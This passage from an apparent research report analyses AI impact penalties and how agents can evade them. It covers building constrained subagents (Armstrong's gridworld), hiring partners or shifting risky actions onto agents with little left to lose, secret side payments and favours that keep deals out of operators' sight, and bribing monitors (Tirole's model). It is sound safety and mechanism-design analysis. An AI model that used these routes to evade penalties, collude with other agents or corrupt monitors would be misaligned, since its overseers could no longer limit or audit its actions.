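Both measures need a baseline, and two are relevant here. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Researchers moved to the stepwise version because the plain one can reward an agent for undoing its own work. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to let it break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

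Relative reachability and AUP are indexical, which is the term *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses for measures that depend on what a particular agent can attain. In linguistics, words like "I" and "here" are indexical because their meaning depends on who is speaking. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly notes that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options.

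A non-indexical measure looks at the world itself. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this "twenty billion questions". If X is the event that someone switches the AI on, and V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

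R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

An agent that took over the world would disturb many of these quantities at once. The formula gives the same penalty whether the agent disturbs them itself or gets something else to do it.

### Armstrong's subagent argument

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can get round an indexical measure by building a second agent. Robot A moves about a gridworld, one square per turn. It gets its reward when any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The penalty is based on a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. When A is k moves from the red button, its attainable value for that goal is γ^k.

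A starts eight moves from the red button. With γ = 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), its starting value is 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, and A's value would be 0.9 when it is one move from the red button. A would therefore incur a penalty of up to 0.47 times the weight λ by taking the short corridor. If λ is high, A takes a long, winding corridor that keeps it at least eight moves from the red button.

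Three parts lie near the starting point, and A can assemble them into another robot, S. Suppose S walks down the short corridor while A stays at base. When S is one move from the red button, A is still eight moves away, so A's attainable value remains 0.43 and A incurs no penalty. S presses the blue button, and A gets its reward sooner than it could have alone.

This works only if A cannot give S orders. If A could shout "go south" and S obeyed, A could have S press the red button on the next turn, and A's attainable value would jump to 0.9. A therefore has to give up some control over S to escape the penalty. It programs S early, makes the program hard to change, and attaches the legs last, so that it could never redirect a nearly finished robot.

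How freely S can act depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, A programs S to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. While building S, A could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured power does not change. Once S is running, A does nothing forever. The penalty compares A's action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever S does.

Under the inaction baseline, S must not set off to press the red button, because A could then wait for S to arrive, and A's attainable value would rise towards 1. S may still pass next to the button, so the ban on being able to press it has weakened to a ban on pressing it.

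Armstrong also changes the map so that A cannot reach the blue button without coming close to the red one. Building S then has a lower penalty than any other way of getting the reward, so the penalty itself gives A a reason to build S.

Measures that penalise a loss of power are harder to evade. Suppose S has no legs, and A must hand over its own. A can then no longer reach the red button, so its attainable value falls to zero and it is penalised. A can avoid this by keeping S obedient, because it can then order S to the button instead of walking there itself. AUP penalises both increases and decreases in attainable value, so under the inaction baseline A has to balance the two. For example, S might have the only legs and obey A's orders, but stay just far enough from the red button that A's attainable value remains at its starting level. Armstrong compares this to spending one's cash while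 keeping a bank card.

His comparison of the three measures, under the inaction baseline, comes out as follows.

| Measure | Can the agent build a useful subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly |

A subagent neutralises all three penalties when they use the stepwise baseline. Armstrong thinks this undermines the spirit of AUP more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power, while relative reachability was meant to keep options open.

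Armstrong worked out these policies by hand, so the gridworld shows that such a plan exists, but not that a trained agent would find it. A second agent isn't essential to evading the penalty either. If A could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could pass the red button without ever being able to press it. Armstrong concludes that, in general, an agent can evade a penalty on what it is able to do by restricting its own future actions.

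### Turner's reply and later caveats

Alexander Turner, who introduced AUP with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, responded in 2020 by changing the auxiliary goal. He made the agent's own task its only auxiliary goal and penalised only increases in its ability to achieve that task. Let V_R(s) be the most that the agent can earn on its task R from state s, and let s_a and s_∅ be the states that follow action a and doing nothing. The penalty becomes

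λ · max(E[V_R(s_a)] − E[V_R(s_∅)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

In the gridworld, A could gain power over the blue button without changing its power over the red button. Turner's version closes this loophole. A subagent that kept the penalty at zero would have to keep A from getting better at its own task, so A would have little reason to build it.

Armstrong also described a way round this, though Turner credits Ofer, another participant in the discussion, with pointing it out first. A programs S so that if A finishes it on turn N, S holds A back for one turn and then pursues A's task. If A instead pauses and finishes S on turn N+1, S pursues the task at once. Both paths have the same expected value, so continuing to build never looks like a gain in power compared with pausing. Once S exists, A can stay idle for ever, as before.

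Turner largely accepted the point about agents that restrict their own future actions. He still expected a better definition of inaction to solve the problem, since earlier objections to AUP had been fixable. He also granted that none of his other fixes had resolved this objection, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

Naiff and Goel accept the argument but note two conditions. The agent must not control the subagent once it starts to act, and the subagent must be restricted enough that creating it brings no penalty. They think these restrictions are loose. They also regard the subagent as a symptom of a wider problem, because an agent could instead persuade a human to act on its behalf.

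They are less confident than Armstrong, whose table lists relative reachability as safe. A subagent does not break this measure directly, but it can make the agent more powerful, and a powerful enough agent can cause large changes while keeping all its old options open. More power also makes the twenty billion questions measure easier to get around, though they expect it to be less affected.

### Replacing the subagent with a paid partner

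A subagent that A builds differs from an independent agent that A must pay. No source reports a test of the gridworld with a paid partner, so what follows is inference from how the measures work.

The central step also works with several agents. An indexical penalty measures what A itself could do, so if partner B walks down the short corridor and would not take orders from A, A's measured power does not change. A can skip the delicate stage of building B, because B already exists. B exists in the baseline world too, so its presence does not count as a change made by A.

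If B would do anything for a fee, A could pay it to press the red button, so having B next to that button would count towards A's power almost as much as having an obedient subagent there. A would incur a smaller penalty with a partner that sells only one service. In practice, the software that computes the penalty might not model what A could buy, in which case even a partner willing to do anything for a fee would not add to the penalty. The fee itself can also add to it, because spending money leaves A less able to pursue many goals and AUP would penalise that loss, though a small payment might add very little.

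Unlike S, B may also have its own penalty. If B started from the same place as A, under the same rule, it would incur the same penalty for walking past the red button, and A would gain nothing by hiring it. A gains from hiring B if B has a lower penalty weight or no penalty, or if B normally works near the red button and so gains no power by passing it. These differences play the same role as the gaps between shadow prices in the token example. The agent with the smallest penalty for the impact causes it, and A can share the benefit of the lower penalty.

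Finally, A could rely on S because A had written its program. But B might take the money and do nothing, so A needs some reason to trust B to keep the bargain.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses subagents that an agent builds. It gives the agent five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing its task. Any subagent it starts must inherit all five. Nayebi proves a bound on how likely the agent is to violate the safety aims, even when it has learned them with some error. The low-impact aim adapts AUP to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The single-step version compares how well the world satisfies various auxiliary goals before and after the agent acts, rather than how well the agent could achieve them. This makes it more similar to twenty billion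 questions than the original AUP was.

Inheritance would stop A from building an S with no limits. It does not cover a partner B that A hires, because A did not write B's values. It also does not determine the total penalty on a group of penalised agents, which still depends on the shape of the penalty function.

### Alice and Bob

Armstrong and Levinstein describe two agents that are each low-impact by their own measure but have a very large effect together. They intend this, because a strict penalty on impact could stop an AI from doing anything useful, so they look for safe ways to allow a particular large effect.

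In one example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice to output the correct x-coordinate and Bob to output the correct y-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, and must have low impact in those worlds. Bob has the same instructions about Alice.

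If Bob is off, nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses, whatever Alice does. Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off, so she can give the correct x-coordinate without causing any large change in them. Bob reasons in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest switching each AI on with a signal that has a tiny chance of getting lost. Both are almost certainly on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

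The penalty still rules out other large effects. If Alice hid something dangerous in her output, or escaped and began to reshape the world, the change would show up even if Bob were off.

The design fails if Alice and Bob can observe each other. A robot that must act as though Bob were off, but can see Bob working, needs some complicated explanation for what it sees, and its behaviour becomes undefined. Agents that bargain have to know about each other, so Alice and Bob are not an example of a side contract. But they show that an operator could test each agent with the other switched off, find both harmless, and still get a very large effect from running them together.

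The result would change if Alice were compared with a world in which Bob is on. Her coordinate would then turn a miss into a hit, so she would be responsible for the whole effect, and by the same reasoning so would Bob. Together they would be penalized for twice the actual impact, and a hundred agents that each supplied an essential part would be penalized for a hundred times the impact. Dividing a joint penalty, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian do, avoids both undercounting and overcounting the impact.

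Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which would remove a reason for them to coordinate. But Alice and Bob are indifferent in this way, and their indifference is what allows the large effect, so indifference alone cannot keep the combined impact small.

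### Impact penalties in 2026

The design of these penalties was already unsettled for a single agent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) lists open problems with all three parts of the formula. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car. A measure that treats all change alike might lead an agent running a chemical plant to release a small amount of toxic waste instead of a larger amount of oxygen. And as designers lower the penalty weight step by step, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to acting dangerously.

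*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* deals with the penalty weight and brings the idea to language models. Its authors, Overman and Bayati, replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models that score each proposed action. The penalty adds up how far the scores of an action differ from those of a cautious default. After each step the software adjusts the weight:

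λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η is the step size. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after safe ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at or below α if the default is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

A test of this used 300 real software bugs. A coding agent proposed three fixes for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. With no penalty, the system deployed a flawed fix in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the bugs. With the penalty set to a 5% target, it deployed a flawed fix in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the bugs. Always choosing the smallest fix solved 12%.

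Each decision concerned one agent's proposal. If two agents each contributed half of a flaw, and neither half looked suspicious, the overseers might find no reason to object to either. The experiment did not test this. Overman and Bayati also say that a guarantee about average harm is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

Research on language-model agents has mostly used methods other than impact penalties. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have usually looked for side effects during evaluation or blocked risky actions while the agents run. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for specific harmful actions that software can check, such as deleting a database. On a benchmark in which agents typed real commands, this training cut harmful actions about sixfold and roughly tripled productive ones. Penalising only listed actions avoids having to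 define impact, but an agent could still ask a partner without this training to take them.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is the closest experiment to trade between agents. It studied favours between language-model agents, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the agents who asked for favours succeeded less often by the same amount. An automatic check that reported downstream errors helped agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The penalty depended on damage to the other team, not on the helper's own power, so an agent could not escape it by keeping its own options unchanged.

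### Agents with little left to lose

Some penalties stop rising once they reach a maximum. Krakovna and colleagues examined a simple penalty called unreachability, which equals 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible action brings it to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and every possible push was irreversible and so had the same penalty. The agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. This happened with every baseline they tried.

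A cap on each agent's penalty encourages a group to concentrate the damage in one agent. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that has already broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking more, so the others can leave the remaining breakages to it. Relative reachability does not have this fault, because each further breakage makes more states unreachable and so raises the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no upper limit and a task reward with a low one, so that no gain could ever outweigh a large impact. An operator who relies on punishment cannot achieve this, because an agent can lose only what it still has. Suppose the worst an operator can do is shut an agent down, which costs the agent V, the value of everything it still expects to gain. If a risky action leads to shutdown with probability p, the expected cost to the agent is

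p · V

Suppose an action is worth 8 to agent A but carries a 10% chance of shutdown for whichever agent performs it. A has future tasks worth 200, so its expected loss from acting is 20 and it doesn't act. Agent B has nearly finished its last task and has only 5 left to gain, so its expected loss is 0.5. If A pays B any amount between 0.5 and 8 to perform the action, both gain. If shutdown would also forfeit the payment, B needs more than p · V / (1 − p), or about 0.56, where p is the chance of shutdown and V is what B has left to gain.

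More monitoring may not help. For B's expected loss to match the 8 that A would pay in advance, the probability of shutdown would have to be 8/5, which is impossible. The group's restraint depends on the member with the lowest p · V, however much the others have at stake. This is a deduction from the model. A later section covers whether AI agents actually pass risks to those near the end of their budgets.

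An orchestrator that can start sub-agents may be able to create such a partner instead of looking for one. A sub-agent started for a single risky step has almost nothing to lose from the moment it begins.

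## Why agents pay one another and what makes the bargain hold

### Promising first and acting second

Two agents can trade only if each has a reason to accept the deal and a reason to keep it. Economists study the reasons for accepting with a two-stage game. Each player first promises the others payments that depend on how everyone later acts, and then the players act, knowing all the promises.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, work out where such promises lead. Let x be the list of everyone's actions, v_i(x) what player i gets from them, and t_ij(x) the amount that i has promised to pay j if x happens. Player i then ends up with

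U_i(x, t) = v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} (t_ji(x) − t_ij(x))

Promises of payment change which actions each player finds worthwhile, but the group's total payoff for any given set of actions stays the same because one player receives what another pays.

Jackson and Wilkie's main example applies to two research agents, A and B, that share a set of badly formatted articles. Each can clean up half of them, at a cost of 5 to itself. The first half finished is worth 4 to each agent, and the second is worth 3. In the table, A's result comes first.

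| | B cleans | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B are each better off not cleaning, whatever the other does, so both do nothing and get 0, although they could have had 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own action.

Now suppose each agent promises the other 2 for cleaning.

| | B cleans | B does not |
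|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B cleans, A gets 2 whether or not it cleans. If B does not, A gets 1 by cleaning and 0 otherwise. Cleaning is never the worse choice, so both agents cleaning is now an equilibrium, and a slightly larger promise would make cleaning strictly better. The two payments cancel out, so an operator who looked only at net transfers would not see them.

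### Why the best deal can unravel

A can do better if B's promise stands but A replaces its own with an offer to pay B 1.1 for each half that either of them cleans.

| | B cleans | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A's promise to pay when A cleans makes cleaning unattractive to A, and B can see that A will not clean. B's best reply is to clean for a gain of 0.1. A gets 2.9, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

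B could do the same to A. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if no one else could make promises. Here it is 3 for each agent. They prove that, with two players, no outcome lasts unless both get at least their solo payoffs. The agents would need 6 in total but have at most 4 to share. In every remaining equilibrium, the agents choose their promises at random and lose part of the possible gain.

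The published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), states the general result that promises of this kind do not always lead to an efficient outcome (one with the largest total payoff for the players), even when everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing. The players can miss this outcome, which the usual reading of Coase suggests they should reach, because each uses its promises to change the game in its own favour.

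Small changes in the payoffs can make the deal hold. Suppose each agent got 3 if both cleaned and 1 if neither did, and if only one cleaned, it got 0 and the other got 4. The solo payoffs would still be 3, and the agents could settle on cleaning together. The efficient deal is also available when only one side's action affects the other, as when a steel mill dirties a nearby laundry's washing. Many quota trades are one-sided in this way, because A has spare quota that B needs, so the unravelling probably protects operators less than the cleaning example suggests.

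An outcome that is efficient for the players can also be bad for everyone else. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, two firms that compete on price can use promises to keep the price at the monopoly level, but two firms that compete on quantity cannot share the full monopoly profit. They note that the second result is good for customers.

Jackson and Wilkie argue that it matters little whether players make their promises at the same time or in turn. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds, however, that alternating offers allow more efficient equilibria of a certain type.

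The number of players affects whether a player can bind itself by promising payments. Suppose A wants to commit to never taking some action, and promises to pay each other player a large sum M if it does. With two players, B can undo this by promising to pay M back. With three, B would have to pay A 2M while receiving only M. Players in larger groups can therefore bind themselves, and Jackson and Wilkie prove that they can support any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that players do not coordinate to undo each other's promises. If that holds, the ten research agents would find it easier to sustain a joint plan than two would.

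### Payments between learning agents

Jackson and Wilkie's players reason about every promise, but many automated agents, such as the bidding software in online advertising auctions, learn by trial and error. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) apply the two-stage game to such agents. Each user first sets a payment policy, which fixes how much their agent pays each of the other agents after every possible outcome. The agents then play the same game many times, taking the payments into account. They are no-regret learners, so in the long run each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that turned out best.

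Never paying is stable if no user would gain by being the first to pay. To test for this, let x be what the agents learn to do without payments, y some other outcome, and w the total payoff. User i gains by paying the agents to move from x to y when

w(y) − w(x) > Σ_{j≠i} R_j(x, y)

R_j(x, y) is the most player j could get if the others played their parts in y, minus what j gets now. It measures how much of the gain user i must leave to j.

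In the cleaning example, the agents learn to do nothing. If A's user pays for B to clean alone, the total rises by 3. B's best alternative is to keep doing nothing and get 0, so R_B is 0 and A's user can keep almost all of the 3. If A's user wants both agents to clean, the total rises by 4, but B could get 4 by leaving the work to A, the same temptation that made the efficient deal fail. R_B is then 4, and A's user keeps nothing.

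Kolumbus and colleagues prove that never paying is unstable in a wide range of games, including the two most familiar auctions. Suppose an item is worth 10 to A's user and 6 to B's, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid truthfully, A pays 6. A's user can instead have A pay B one cent whenever B bids zero, and promise B an enormous sum if A bids anything but 10. A learns to always bid 10, and B learns that it cannot win at a profit, so it bids zero and takes the cent. The auctioneer's revenue falls to almost nothing, and A hardly ever has to pay the promised sum.

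When the winner pays its own bid, the best one-sided policy for A's user is to pay B half of B's value, or 3, whenever B bids zero. A then averages 4.9 a round and B 3, compared with 4 and 0 without payments. Bids stay below 3 instead of settling around 6. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 such auctions with a standard learning algorithm, and the bids closely matched the theory.

With two players, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both at least as well off as they were without payments, because a player who lost from them could cancel the other's payments by promising to return them. A third player cannot always cancel a deal between two others, and may lose from it. The auctioneer is not a player in the game, and a principal whose limits assume that agents do not make deals with one another is in much the same position.

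Kolumbus and colleagues warn designers and regulators that a market's rules may work as intended until participants start to deal outside it, and that users have good reason to let their agents do so. They point to trading bots in blockchain markets, which already make payments conditional on actions to get their transactions processed first. Their theorems apply to learning algorithms that face fixed payment policies for a long time, so extending them to language-model agents that strike a single deal in words is an inference.

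### Agents with goals and limits on payment

*Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) models agents that put an assigned goal before any cost and compare costs only between outcomes that serve the goal equally well. In one example, each of two agents controls a light switch. Agent *a* wants *b*'s switch on, and *b* wants both on. It costs *a* 5 to turn its switch on and 4 to turn it off, while *b*'s switch costs 2 either way. Without a side payment, *a* turns its switch off because that costs less, and *b* misses its goal. If *b* offers to bear 3 of *a*'s cost of turning on, both switches go on, at a final cost of 2 to *a* and 5 to *b*. Any offer above 1 would have been enough, so *b* has a reason to offer less than 3.

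An agent that puts its goal above any payment will pay whatever is needed to reach it. Jackson and Wilkie showed that with three or more ordinary players, every equilibrium of the original game can survive when players are allowed to promise one another payments. This does not always hold for agents with such goals. Turrini constructs a three-player game in which an equilibrium does not survive, because an agent that is missing its goal will always outbid the existing arrangement.

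Turrini also limits how much each player may end up with after all payments. If anyone exceeds the limit, every player pays a penalty based on the largest excess. Turrini proves that no player exceeds the limit in equilibrium. A player over its limit can shrink the penalty by paying part of the excess to another player, and because this payment is the same in every outcome, it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Such a limit may therefore spread the payments around without stopping them.

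A cap on what agents can pay out would probably weaken some promises more than others. An agent with 20 dollars cannot credibly promise an enormous sum to commit itself to a course of action, but it can still pay another agent a cent to bid zero.

### Why the second party delivers

All these models assume that promises are binding. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, a bond held by a third party, and the courts as reasons they might be, but do not model any of them. Courts are unlikely to help agents whose deal breaks their operator's rules. If B pays first, A may keep the payment and do nothing.

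Language models seem to give little weight to promises that nothing enforces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by letting the others down. When the games were played only once and nothing enforced cooperation, the models consistently let each other down.

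The table lists five ways to make a bargain hold and what each requires.

| Means | Memory | Identity | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Whether this partner delivered before | The partner must be recognisable | A channel that lasts for many deals |
| Reputation | A record of everyone's conduct | Every trader needs a lasting name | A record that all traders can read |
| Escrow or smart contract | The terms of the deal | None, if the deposit covers the deal | A third party or program that can check the work |
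| Simultaneous exchange | None | None | A system that makes both transfers or neither |
| Favours | Who owes whom | The partner must be recognisable | A channel that lasts until the return favour |

**Repeated dealing** works when future business is worth more than cheating once. Suppose B pays A a price p in advance for work that costs A an amount c, and after each deal there is a probability δ that they will deal again. If A always delivers, it expects (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If A cheats, it keeps p once and B never returns. A therefore delivers when

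δ ≥ c/p

In the earlier token example, the work cost A 1 cent and was worth 5 cents to B. At a price of 3 cents, A stays honest if the chance of another deal is at least one in three. A higher price makes A more reliable, so B may choose to pay more than it has to.

The arrangement fails if both agents know which deal will be the last. A has no reason to deliver in that deal, so B will not pay for it. The deal before it then becomes the last that matters, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier deal. Agents can estimate from a token budget roughly when their dealings will end. An agent that keeps no notes between sessions also cannot punish a partner for cheating in an earlier one. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition lost much of its effect when models faced varied partners.

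**Reputation** lets agents deal with strangers, provided that they can see how those strangers treated others. A simple count of broken deals may not be enough, because an agent that refuses to serve a known cheat looks uncooperative unless the record also shows whom it refused and why. A larger problem is that an agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, which is the Sybil problem again. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and end AI agents at will, so agents may lack the stable reputation on which long-term cooperation depends. Agents that trade against the rules also risk exposure, because a record open to every trader may be open to the operator too.

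Escrow removes the need for trust between the parties because a third party holds the payment and releases it when the work is done. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding such a party, a third player with no actions and no stake of its own, lets two players support an efficient outcome that leaves neither worse off than before. A smart contract replaces the third party with a program, usually on a blockchain, that makes the payment automatically. The program can check that a file has arrived, but it needs a reliable source of information to check whether the contents are any good.

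Wyse and colleagues tested automatic enforcement on language-model agents. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one player needs the other's chips. Before moving, the players can negotiate one of three types of contract. The first lists the squares on which each will pay for the other, and software transfers the chips when they are due. A player who cannot pay when the contract requires it scores zero. In the second, a player promises the other up to 20 points from its final score if it reaches the goal, which is a side payment in the full sense. The third is in ordinary language, and another model reads the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the move.

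In one experiment, contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Tewolde and colleagues found that payment contracts and mediators, which are third parties that act for every player who delegates to them, worked best among capable models. Cooperation rose further when they simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, so stronger pressure to do well for oneself made these bargains more common. In both experiments the researchers enforced the agreements. Agents hiding a deal from their operator would have to find or build their own means of enforcement, and whoever runs an escrow service could keep the deposit or report the deal.

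In a **simultaneous exchange**, neither side has to wait for the other to deliver. In ordinary trades on Wyse and colleagues' board, the chips change hands as soon as the other player accepts. Tokens and access keys could change hands the same way if the software allows it, but work takes time. Agents can get close to a simultaneous exchange by splitting a job into instalments, so that neither has more than one instalment at risk, though some things, such as a single password, can't be split. Instalments also require extra messages. If each one needs its own request and report, at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens as in the earlier example, coordinating a search in four parts uses 12,000 of the buyer's tokens instead of 3,000.

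**Favours** need no currency. Agent A runs a search for B today, and B runs one for A next week. Wyse and colleagues included a version in which players agreed to pay for each other's later moves, but a player could later refuse to pay or have no chips left. Favours also fail when A never needs anything that B can do, or when the two disagree about what a search is worth. They suit agents that want to avoid notice, because no payment appears in any account.

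Language-model agents may not always need an incentive to do favours, since those in *The Helpful Agent Problem* granted most of the favours that others asked of them. If models help because their training has made them helpful, one agent can get another to do work without paying it or having to enforce a bargain.

### Payment to an agent that wants nothing for itself

Experiments such as these usually tell each agent to maximise its own score. A working agent has a task instead, so a payment is useful to it only if it helps with the task. A research agent, for example, could use spare tokens or access to a paywalled article. Money is useful too, as long as it can buy something that helps. Turrini's agents fit this description fairly well. An agent that cannot finish its task alone may offer a great deal for help, but it will not abandon the task for any bribe.

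An agent that has finished its task may have 40,000 tokens left. It has no use for anything another agent offers in exchange, and it loses nothing by giving the tokens away. Whether it helps therefore depends on its instructions and training rather than on what it is offered.

Agents with a shared goal may not need payment. Suppose A and B work for the same company on the same review, and each counts the benefit and cost to both. They then compare only the totals in the first table of this section.

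| | B cleans | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 4 | 3 |
| A does not | 3 | 0 |

Cleaning is now the better choice for each agent, whatever the other does, so they need no promise or enforcement. Trade in tokens works the same way, because agents that care only about their total gain do not care how it is divided. They still need to know who has spare tokens, but a shared task list would show them. If an operator closed every payment channel, B could no longer buy A's tokens, but A could still spend them on B's work.

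A common goal removes the need for agents to pay one another, and operators often give one to agents that work on parts of the same job. Being copies of the same model does not remove that need. Wyse and colleagues always paired a model with an identical copy and told each to maximise its own score. The copies still had to bargain, and they did poorly on boards where one could finish alone and the other could not.

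If agents do not want money, fining them may not work either. The law has traditionally used self-interest to keep people who act for others in line, through pay, fines, the loss of a licence or damage to reputation. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever their programming tells them to. On this view, a fine deters an AI agent only if someone has made avoiding fines one of its goals. Designers could build agents that value their own wealth, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. An agent with its own money to protect would also be easier to bribe.

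Fines can still influence the company that runs the agent. An operator can also penalize the agent by taking away something it needs for its task, such as tokens or running time. This should matter even to an agent with no interest in money, but a partner that has more than it needs could make up the loss.

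## Designing rules for agents who can make secret side contracts

### One liar and two

Even when agents can enforce a bargain, an operator can look for rules under which no bargain is worth making. Economists call this work mechanism design. A designer decides what messages the parties may send and what follows from each combination of messages. The parties know things that the designer does not, such as what a task costs them, and they send whatever messages suit them best. The designer tries to choose rules under which this self-interest leads to the intended outcome. Hammond (2018), in *Allocation Mechanisms, Incentives, and Endemic Institutional Externalities*, calls a mechanism strategyproof if each party does best by reporting the truth, whatever the others do. The main results in this field are proofs about idealised parties, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

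A rule can stop any single agent from gaining by lying but still let two agents gain by lying together, as in the second-price auction from the previous section. The item was worth 10 to A and 6 to B, so with truthful bids A wins, pays 6 and gains 4. Neither can do better by lying alone, because a bidder's own bid never sets the price it pays.

But A can pay B to bid zero and get the item for nothing. With u_i for agent i's payoff, the rule satisfies

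u_i(truth) ≥ u_i(any lie by i alone)

for each agent, but a pair that can share its gains also has to satisfy

u_A(truth) + u_B(truth) ≥ u_A(any joint lie) + u_B(any joint lie)

Here the left side of the joint condition is 4 and the right side can reach 10.

### Tirole's principal, supervisor and agent

The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1986 with a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. Suppose each report costs a worker agent either 2 or 4 dollars to produce, and only the worker knows which. If the worker claims the high cost, the company orders five reports and pays 20 dollars. A low-cost worker that makes this claim spends 10 dollars and keeps the other 10.

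The company therefore adds a monitor, which sometimes finds proof that the worker's cost is low. The monitor can hide the proof but cannot forge it. A flat wage for the monitor is enough if it never colludes with the worker, because it then gains nothing by hiding the proof. If they can collude, the worker will pay the monitor up to 10 to hide it.

Secret payments often lose value on the way. The worker may have to pay with something the monitor finds less useful than money, for instance. Tirole's 1986 model had no such loss, but he added one in a 1992 version. If 80% of a bribe's value reaches the monitor, the most that it can get for silence is 8, so an honest report has to bring it at least that much more than silence does:

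s(report) − s(silence) ≥ k · G = 0.8 × 10 = 8

where s is the monitor's pay, k is the share of a bribe that arrives and G is the worker's gain from a concealed report.

If the monitor's pay can never fall below zero, the company pays the monitor 8 each time the proof turns up and saves 10, for a net gain of 2. If bribes reach the monitor in full, the company gains nothing from using a monitor.

The company does better if it can also fine the monitor. Suppose the proof turns up 20% of the time. The company can pay 6.4 for a report and charge 1.6 for silence, which keeps the gap at 8 and costs nothing on average. This works if the monitor does not mind risk. A monitor that dislikes risk wants compensation for the gamble, which a standard approximation puts at

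(r/2) · q · (1 − q) · (k·G)²

where r measures its dislike of risk and q is the chance of finding proof. Because of the square, doubling the worker's gain makes the compensation four times as large.

The company can also reduce the temptation by ordering only four reports from a worker that claims the high cost. A false claim then brings the worker 8 instead of 10, so the monitor's reward can fall to 6.4. The drawback is that the company gets one fewer report whenever the high cost is real.

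### The collusion-proofness principle

Tirole's collusion-proofness principle holds that the principal loses nothing by considering only rules under which no side contract is worthwhile. Suppose that under some rule, the company overpays the worker by 10, and the worker gives all of it to the monitor as a bribe to hide the proof. The bribe is worth only 8 to the monitor. If the company had instead paid the monitor 8 to report, the worker and the monitor would be just as well off, and the company would have saved the 2 lost in the bribe. More generally, the principal can write into the official rules whatever a side contract would have brought about, so the side contract has nothing to add.

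The argument holds only if the principal knows which monitors would take a bribe. Suppose only some would, and the company can't tell which. If it pays every monitor 8 per proof, it also pays the honest ones, who would have reported anyway. If it pays nothing, it loses 10 whenever a corruptible monitor finds the proof. With a share c of corruptible monitors, that loss averages 10c per proof, which is less than 8 when c is below 80%. The company may then prefer to tolerate some bribery.

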